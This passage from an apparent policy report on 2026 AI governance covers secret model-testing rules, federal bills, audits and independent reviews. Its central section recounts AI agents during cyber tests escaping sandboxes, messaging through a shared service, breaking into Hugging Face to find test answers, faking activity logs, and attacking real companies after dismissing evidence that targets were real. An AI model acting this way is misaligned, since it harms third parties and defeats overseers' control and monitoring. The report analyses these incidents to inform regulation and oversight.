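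There are serious reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. Criminals and hostile governments would learn from a published threshold for hacking ability which skills American agencies fear most, and so which models are worth stealing or copying. If the tests use real security flaws that nobody has fixed, publishing them would help attackers directly. A developer that knew the exact test could also train its model to score just below the threshold.

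Officials have not made this argument for the framework itself. One told Axios that unclassified rules are not necessarily something "we are going to broadcast" to everyone. The White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons (*White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*). The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

De Mooy replies that export-control rules have published thresholds for decades, such as encryption key lengths and computer hardware performance figures, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The comparison is good but not exact. An engineer knows the key length from the design, but a company can learn how well its model hacks only by testing it, and here the test is secret. Still, a public threshold need not be precise. The government could require a review of any model that breaks into a simulated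 network of a stated difficulty without help, and use classified tests for borderline cases. AISI's public report on Zero Energy is a precedent.

The security argument also covers only part of what the White House has withheld. The critics have the better case on how long a review can last, how a hospital becomes a trusted partner and where a company can complain, because those details seem unlikely to help a hacker.

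The critics agree on little else. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants enforceable federal rules, argues that rules for protecting the public do not work if only the companies know them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours lighter regulation, fears a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) objects that the government will keep the reasoning behind its decisions hidden. Some smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

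Secrecy may also make the scheme less effective. Semafor reports industry concern that companies left out of the briefing may not volunteer their models, because they know too little about what they would be agreeing to.

### Two bills that would put the rules into law

Within two days of Trump signing the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In July they released a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The table compares the two proposals, using the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* and *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (2026).

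| | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who must publish a safety framework | Developers with more than $500 million in revenue | Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
| Outside checks | Licensed auditors check compliance and the adequacy of the framework | Yearly compliance audits, plus continuous assessment of the very largest developers |
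| Emergency power over a model | None | Commerce secretary can suspend or restrict it |
| Usual maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation per day |
| Effect on state laws | Blocks laws aimed at AI model development, for three years | Blocks new state duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |

The June draft would establish CAISI in law and authorise $100 million a year for it from 2027 to 2029, ten times its present budget. The draft's most important addition to the approach in California's SB 53 is that outside auditors would judge whether a company's safety framework is good enough, as well as whether the company follows it. A vague framework that satisfies SB 53 might therefore fail the audit.

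The draft's effect on state laws caused the most controversy. It would not affect general laws or rules on the use of AI, but would probably suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which regulate developers. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that the industry would use the clause in court to get state measures struck down (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

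The FRONTIER Act answers several of De Mooy's questions better than the executive order does. The Commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Each order would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Congress would receive every order.

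The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Agencies might still be able to use export controls for another stated reason, such as keeping a technology from foreign rivals.

Some of the bill's definitions are stronger than California's. According to its summary, unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control are reportable incidents even if no one is hurt. The standard for the largest developers looks weaker, because their safeguards need only ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A company that expects its model to cure diseases could use that to justify a lot of danger. The bill also does not require government testing before release, which was the main idea of the order. Trahan argues that oversight of frontier models belongs in a civilian agency "where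 it can be seen and questioned".

### Prospects after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take over in January 2027, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). House Republicans therefore have a reason to pass the summer's AI bill quickly. They hope to do so before 3 January, according to Obernolte, cited in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's report *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill described in the report, which includes $100 million a year for CAISI, matches the June draft.

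Democrats have much less reason to settle before then. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place, which she calls a "federal floor" (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The revision would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

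Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, would also reject a bill that treats federal standards as a ceiling. His AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a powerful system slowed or shut down after a serious incident, but it excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in. Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act comes closest to giving model testing a legal basis, with the National Institute of Standards and Technology in charge (Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026)).

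A Democratic bill would need Republican votes. Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, four more than the Democrats will have, and overriding a Trump veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans. Trump may not support such a bill. In February the White House told Utah legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill much like SB 53, and the bill died. But the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and the industry badly wants one national rule. The most plausible bargain is federal audits and incident reporting in exchange for some limit on state laws, but the two parties still disagree widely on how much authority the states should lose.

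## The AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

By the end of 2026, members of Congress could cite real cases when they argued about incident reporting. Over the summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of how well the models could hack. No customer or criminal had asked the agents to do this. OpenAI and Anthropic had run the tests without the safeguards they put on public versions.

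### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The first signs came in May, during training runs for research models that OpenAI never intended to release. According to the technical report that OpenAI published in August, one agent needed a file that it could not reach from its sandbox, so it left a note asking for it in a shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents began leaving notes too. By 26 May, agents had turned the service into a message board and used a flaw in it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both at about that time.

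Staff traced a monitoring alert from 27 June to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can attack flawed software, and saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages. On-call responders advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI opened a security incident on 5 July, rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

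The agents went looking for the answers to their test and inferred that Hugging Face might host them. They found users' access credentials exposed on the internet and, from 11 to 13 July, broke into part of the company's production systems. Agents ran code on 41 of its servers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local.

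Much of this did nothing to improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the answer, but some had read the test's public description and believed that the grader would also check how they had got it. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. The tasks were also part of the problem. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

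Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the break-in before OpenAI noticed it, and the company first made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). By then it had closed the flaws, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens, but it did not know whose agents had attacked it. Staff used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to analyse the attack records because commercial AI models had refused, as their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

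On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began, and was triggered by agents attacking OpenAI's infrastructure rather than Hugging Face's. The next day the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI informed the public on 21 July. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg that OpenAI had also been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

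That first notice did not mention the warnings from May, June and early July, which OpenAI described on 26 August. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, published an independent review the same day. But they could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and they agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and responded, according to Mission Local. So the public account of what staff knew in May comes only from OpenAI.

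### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet, and it stopped all cyber tests the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It notified the three affected organisations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July. By then it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incident dated from April.

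The incidents involved six runs, about one in 23,500. In each, Claude's prompt described its environment as a simulation without internet access. The connection was in fact open because Anthropic and Irregular, the security firm that built the test, had misunderstood each other about the setup.

In August, while gathering records for METR to review, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed. One contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, looked more closely at 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. The table covers all four incidents.

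| Model | What it did | When the target looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Broke in after it was unable to abort its task |
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, in four runs, and reached several hundred rows of live data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then used credentials stolen from a security company | Reasoned that the internet must be simulated |
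| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed that everything it attacked was part of the exercise. In September, after closer analysis, it retracted much of that, saying the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and had acted recklessly to finish their tasks. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the incident and added stronger hints that its targets were real, it kept attacking until they gave it unambiguous proof.

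A report filed quickly is likely to be wrong about causes, so a reporting rule needs a second stage, as in the EU's Code of Practice. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists nine items for a report to the AI Office. The first seven belong in the initial report, and the root-cause analysis and any related near-miss data can come later.

### Meta, Irregular and the undisclosed cases

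The Information broke the story of Meta's incident on 6 August, a day after Meta launched its first coding agent, according to Fortune (2026). Meta then said that it was investigating. A misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service. The Information reported that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it had changed the victim's internal environment, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta promised to publish more once it had established the facts, according to Ticong's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). In its first statement, Meta did not say who had noticed the break-in, how long that took or whether it had told the victim.

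Irregular replied that this was the fault Anthropic had already disclosed, and that no model had escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. That may well be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because one contractor's setup let models from two competing developers attack real companies. Anthropic says the same partner built the tests in all four of its incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls this a problem in the "evaluation supply chain".

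AISI dealt with its own test incident much faster. On 28 July its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber test, and contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it. According to AISI, agents had taken 19 unapproved actions in 10 of 122 runs. AISI announced the incident on 4 August. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, which may have made its staff more alert to what left the network.

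Other cases became public without the developer's help. Mission Local reports that Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, and The Next Web mentions researchers who said the agents had used at least ten undisclosed sites. There may be more incidents than those published.

### Why California did not require a report

California's emergency office said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's threshold, and three of the law's four definitions clearly do not fit. Nobody reported a death or an injury, and nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has published suggests damage near the $1 billion that would count as a catastrophe.

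The deception test is a closer call. The review by METR and Redwood Research found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. The law excludes deception only in tests designed to bring it out. KQED reports that this exclusion covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but OpenAI designed ExploitGym to bring out hacking, and the message board began in training runs, which were not evaluations. The bigger obstacle to meeting the test is that the deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk. Faking logs to cheat on a test is far from causing 50 deaths, though an agent that can do this undetected is more worrying than the office's decision implies. The office's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

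SB 53 covers models that a developer has not released. An incident report must state whether the event involved internal use of a model, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. The law therefore missed these incidents because they did not cause the harm it requires, not because they happened before release.

The public could not have obtained a report through a records request in any case, according to CalMatters (2025). Reports go to the governor and legislators, and even they may get a version without what the company considers trade secrets. California requires a company that suffers a data breach to disclose it, but KQED found no comparable duty on a developer whose model did the hacking.

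### Whether the EU AI Act covers a model under test

OpenAI and Anthropic both told EU officials about their incidents, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission found the documents they volunteered insufficient and sent both companies information requests. But some lawyers doubt that the EU AI Act applies at all.

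Their argument rests on Article 2(8), which Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, quotes in its work on internal deployment. The Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI's main research model was an internal prototype that the company never meant to sell, and the attack happened during a test, so on a plain reading the exemption applies.

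Punto Informatico reports a different view from a Commission official, who said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable if a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. This makes sense as policy, since the victims of an escaped model need protection whether or not anyone is selling it. The text of the Act supports it less clearly, because the exemption depends on what the developer has done with the model and does not mention effects on the market. The Commission's best argument may be that the exemption does not cover tests under real-world conditions, as Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out. But that exception seems to be meant for companies that choose to test in the real world, which OpenAI was trying to avoid.

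The Commission has a simpler argument for the part of the attack carried out by GPT-5.6 Sol agents, one of which copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, two days before the break-in, so if the launch included Europe, the model was already on the market there. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a version with fewer safeguards than the product, and that the research model did most of the damage.

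Apollo Research argues that the Act also applies once a company deploys an AI system internally. That reading could matter a great deal for a model that writes its developer's code every day, but it is less relevant here because OpenAI was only testing the research model.

A court may eventually decide when the EU's reporting duty begins. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the AI Office was preparing its first formal cases, against OpenAI and Anthropic, and could open them that month (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). If the lawyers are right, the EU has a sensible list of what reports must contain but doesn't require them until a model is released, while California's duty begins earlier but applies only after someone has been hurt.

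### The October guidance

On 16 October, about two weeks after the White House accord, three federal agencies (NIST, the NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance on incidents like these. It is for organisations that train or test agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, for AI.

Its definitions do not require injury or damage. According to a summary in the National Law Review, an "SI control incident" is an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The policies may be implicit, but they must define the task or maintain human oversight. An "SI control near-miss" is an event that did not become an incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. A control incident originates with the AI system, whereas an ordinary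 cybersecurity incident targets a computer system.

"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to act. If an agent obeys malicious instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, that is mainly an ordinary attack. OpenAI's case clearly qualifies as uninstructed. The agents' unapproved internet access on 26 May probably qualified by itself, and it came more than six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

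Anthropic's incidents are less straightforward, because the company had told Claude to attack and had set no limits on where it could look. But Anthropic did not want Claude to attack strangers, and the guidance counts implicit limits. The guidance also gives exploiting a weakness caused by human error as an example of a control incident, so the Meta case would still meet the definition despite Irregular's defence that nothing had escaped a sandbox.

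The ten practices fall into five stages:

| Stage | Practices | What they involve |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 2 | Limit agents' access, assess the risk before each run, build ways to stop agents quickly, and expect them to find flaws |
| Detect | 2 | Watch the model, its software, the computers and the network, and keep agents away from monitors and logs |
| Respond | 2 | Save model weights, logs and reasoning, shut down affected runs, and pause similar agents |
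| Recover | 1 | Rebuild from verified copies and restart only after checking that containment works |
| Report | 3 | Tell affected parties, the government and, where required, the public |

OpenAI's staff detected the problem on 27 June but responded wrongly by letting the test continue. Recovery would have been harder to get right. One recommended check is to replay the incident and see whether the new controls catch it. OpenAI might well have passed that check, because its July repairs closed the route that agents had used in June, but agents then found another way out within about a day. The more useful advice here is to expect agents to keep finding flaws and to isolate them in several independent ways.

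Evidence also supports the advice to distrust monitors. When Anthropic ran its newer monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on records of the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because they too accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

The guidance invites developers to voluntarily report incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to an NSA centre, after they have met any legal duty to report. A National Law Review article predicts that the practices will become a benchmark in court for whether a company acted reasonably, which could give them more force than their voluntary status suggests.

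### What rules that begin at release would miss

A rule that applies only after a model's release would not have covered the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. OpenAI never intended to sell that model, so the company would not have published a system card for it or offered it for review under the June executive order. Yet OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, its best public model at the time.

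Testing the released product can also understate the risk inside the company. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym. With the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. But developers measure dangerous abilities with the safeguards off, so the version a regulator reads about at release is much safer than the one the company's staff have been running.

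Laws that require more testing will lead to more of these runs, many of them at outside firms. The EU's Code already asks signatories to use external evaluators. A legislator who adds such a duty should probably also set a containment standard, including checks that the internet connection is off. Anthropic now sets its own requirements for partners that test unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

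There is a reasonable argument for leaving disclosure to the companies. Anthropic had no obvious legal duty to search its old tests, and it told the victims four days after it began the search. If every discovery led to a fine, companies would have a reason not to look. A rule can avoid this by punishing concealment rather than the incident itself, as SB 53 mostly does with its penalties for failing to report. OpenAI has asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, according to The Next Web.

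According to the same article, a reporting duty begins only when a company knows something has happened. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and few developers could search 481 million transcripts. A reporting rule therefore also needs a duty to monitor. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. Its staff are now expected to pause the activity behind a serious alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

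If the law had required a report whenever an agent got past its developer's controls, and the alert of 27 June had counted as discovery, California's 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. New York's 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 30 June, 11 days before agents first broke into Hugging Face. A confidential notice to a state office would not have protected Hugging Face by itself, but somebody would have had to explain the message board to OpenAI's lawyers in order to write it. The leaders who approved the restart in July would then have had a better chance of knowing about the message board.

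## Independent audits of AI developers

METR and Redwood Research reviewed only part of the Hugging Face incident, so the public still depends on OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May. An independent audit is a more ambitious check. An auditor who belongs to neither the developer nor the government compares the developer's statements with records the public cannot see, much as an accountant checks a company's financial statements against its books.

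*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed plan for independent audits. It proposes that auditors use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a figure for training compute. Evaluation means judging how good the company's practices are, so a company that accurately described weak safeguards would pass verification but fail evaluation.

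Auditing a developer involves more than testing its models. AISI can find that a model is good at hacking, but its tests don't show who inside the company can copy the weights, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts, or whether managers rushed the safety team to meet a launch date. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to draw a conclusion about a whole company from examining one component. The audits they propose would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction and self-harm. California's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a small part of that range.

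Publishing more information would not replace audits, because some of the decisive details should stay secret. A developer that explained exactly how it tests for weapons knowledge might help people who want weapons. An auditor can read the details and tell everyone else whether the company's conclusion is sound. Brundage and colleagues expect non-public information to become more important, partly because developers may keep dangerous systems for internal use and models may learn to deliberately underperform on tests.

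There is also a commercial argument for audits. Customers cannot tell a developer that spends more on safety from a careless rival that makes the same claims. Some insurers exclude harm from AI because they cannot estimate it. Hospitals, banks and insurers could rely on a credible audit instead of investigating the model themselves.

Preparing for outside review can also improve a company's own checks. Putting together transcripts for METR led Anthropic to discover its fourth incident, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

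### Four levels of assurance

Audits can range from a week of testing a chatbot to a year of work inside a company, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies.

An AAL-1 audit examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information the company supplies. This is the best that anyone in the field does at present, and the paper recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI in general. At AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, takes fewer of the company's statements on trust and looks at risk across the company. The paper sets this as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-4, verification would be continuous, and the auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is technically or organisationally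 feasible yet.

Auditors get more access at higher levels of audit. This can include the model's internals, details of training, governance records, interviews with staff, and records of how the company allocates its computing power. The computing records matter because a hidden training run would need a great many chips, and the company would have to record them as doing something else. To protect secrets, a company could let a few members of the audit team read sensitive material on its premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. It could also have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to hand over, though somebody would need to check that the system was not a subject of the audit.

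Brundage and colleagues also want each audit finding to list the assumptions behind it and expire when one of them stops being true, because a developer can change a model, its software or its filters within days. Auditors would periodically examine slow-changing areas such as governance, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use automated checks for whatever changes daily.

The plan would create a lot of work for auditors, and several of its many authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo Research. That does not make the argument wrong. The plan acknowledges that audits cost money at every level and are worth little without a meaningful standard to audit against.

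### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has probably come closest to doing such work, mostly at Anthropic, which publishes long Risk Reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of the February report where Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field.

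Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey showed little, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and people often answer such questions inaccurately. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" and had overlooked the chance that AI might greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and since the model's release nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in the original report.

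Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. The 186-page report covered February to July and raised the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Misalignment here means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the rating with eight linked claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. The company also published a review of the assessment written by Claude, which is hardly independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

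#### The October review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic gave them only the internal version of the report, which includes passages missing from the public version, and they judged whether the evidence supported the company's case. They describe the review as "relatively lightweight". It was barely an audit by the standard of *Frontier AI Auditing*, because they examined Anthropic's account of its safeguards rather than the safeguards themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any text, but it removed nothing. METR made minor changes after the company's comments but altered none of its conclusions.

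METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July. It based this view mainly on the models' limited abilities, the first of Anthropic's claims, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason for confidence will disappear as models improve, although good safeguards might still keep a stronger model safe.

The reviewers were much harsher about the evidence, calling the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that the methods behind the rating would have detected a higher risk. This criticism is serious because a "low" rating is weak evidence of safety if the method would also give it to a dangerous model. Testing has the same weakness when a model recognises the test and behaves well because of it.

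After reading examples that Anthropic had left out of its public report, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave them out, since describing what a monitor misses could help people evade it, as well as any model that read the description. But someone who read everything Anthropic published would still have thought too highly of the monitoring, with no way to find out.

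#### Closer access in November

A few weeks later METR published a review of a different part of the same report, with far better access. Anthropic had given it the private version and extensive internal data as part of a wider assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR worked on the data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the gain came from AI.

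METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, this time for the models of 15 July. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A disagreement about a threshold is more awkward for a company than a complaint about weak reasoning, because its safety policy is built on thresholds and it alone decides whether a model has reached them. A reader without access to internal data could hardly have raised the issue.

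The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covers. METR's own estimate of Anthropic's speed suggests this is a long time.

### Tests that need no permission

An evaluator can avoid most of these negotiations by testing models from outside. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in early December 2026. It scores models on 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's agents tried something similar when they looked for test answers at Hugging Face.

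According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases across 25 scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places, and at the other end of the ranking, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of cases. Gray Swan also measured prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a text that the model reads. On that test, two other Google models did best, with Anthropic's models close behind. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time, compared with 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

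Gray Swan funds these public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan built 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia. The partnership does not seem to have led to favourable treatment, since Nvidia's model came last on prompt injection.

Outside tests have advantages over METR's kind of review. They need no contract, developers cannot veto them, and the same test can rank a dozen companies. They also cover open-weight models, which *Frontier AI Auditing* mostly leaves aside. But they measure only released products. Gray Swan could not have discovered from its benchmarks that Anthropic's monitoring was weak, or that OpenAI was running an unreleased research model with internet access.

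Two outside tests can also disagree sharply. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, measures cheating with its own test, CheatBench. The table compares some CheatBench scores, reported in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, with Gray Swan's scores.

| Model | Gray Swan's tracker | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) | 78% |
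| Gemini | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 75% |

In both tests, Anthropic's model cheated far less often than Google's and xAI's. But on CheatBench, the second-lowest cheating rate after Opus 5.5 was 39%, for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, so any OpenAI model in that ranking cheated at least that often. GPT-6.2 Astra may have come out too late to be included. Even so, a buyer who saw only one of the two tables would get a very different idea of how often leading models cheat than a buyer who saw only the other. The rates also depend on instructions. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, says telling a model to do its own work can sometimes keep cheating under control.

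### The Illinois audit law

Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of AI developers. Advocates had pushed for audits in the California and New York laws, but neither law included them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 7 July 2026, according to Latham & Watkins. The rest of the act closely resembles the California and New York laws, requiring published safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. Most of it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

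Illinois's AI safety law requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party to audit them every year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later. The revenue threshold is more than $500 million in the preceding year.

According to a summary of the act by Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, the auditor must be qualified and have no financial interest in the developer. A summary and a redacted version of the audit report must be published within 30 days and sent to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The official summary on LegiScan's *IL SB0315* page also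 includes rules on access and on keeping the results, so an auditor in Illinois will not depend entirely on the company's goodwill.

The audit has a narrow scope. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as an audit of compliance with the act's framework requirements, and DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute to the same effect. Cooley (2026) sees the audit requirement as a shift from having companies document how they manage risk to having them show that the process works, and compares it with the audits that the EU's Digital Services Act requires of large platforms.

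Compliance audits are a real improvement on California's rules, under which nobody routinely checks whether a company does what its framework promises. An auditor could report that a developer skipped a test or protected unreleased weights poorly. But the developer writes the framework and can change it. Anthropic changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons between its February and August reports. A compliance auditor would have to apply the new thresholds and would have no obvious ground for objecting to them. Under the draft Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would also judge whether the framework is good enough.

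The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex shows the limits of a compliance audit. An auditor inside OpenAI could have established which safeguards were in place at launch and read the proxy tests behind the company's judgement that the model lacked long-range autonomy. Those facts would have helped everyone, but the auditor's interpretation of the ambiguous condition in OpenAI's framework would have been only another opinion.

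### The White House accord

The national scheme will start sooner and has much less legal force. After the summer's break-ins, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, signed a voluntary accord on 29 September. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, has four "layers of controls and audits":

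- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are operating as intended;
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

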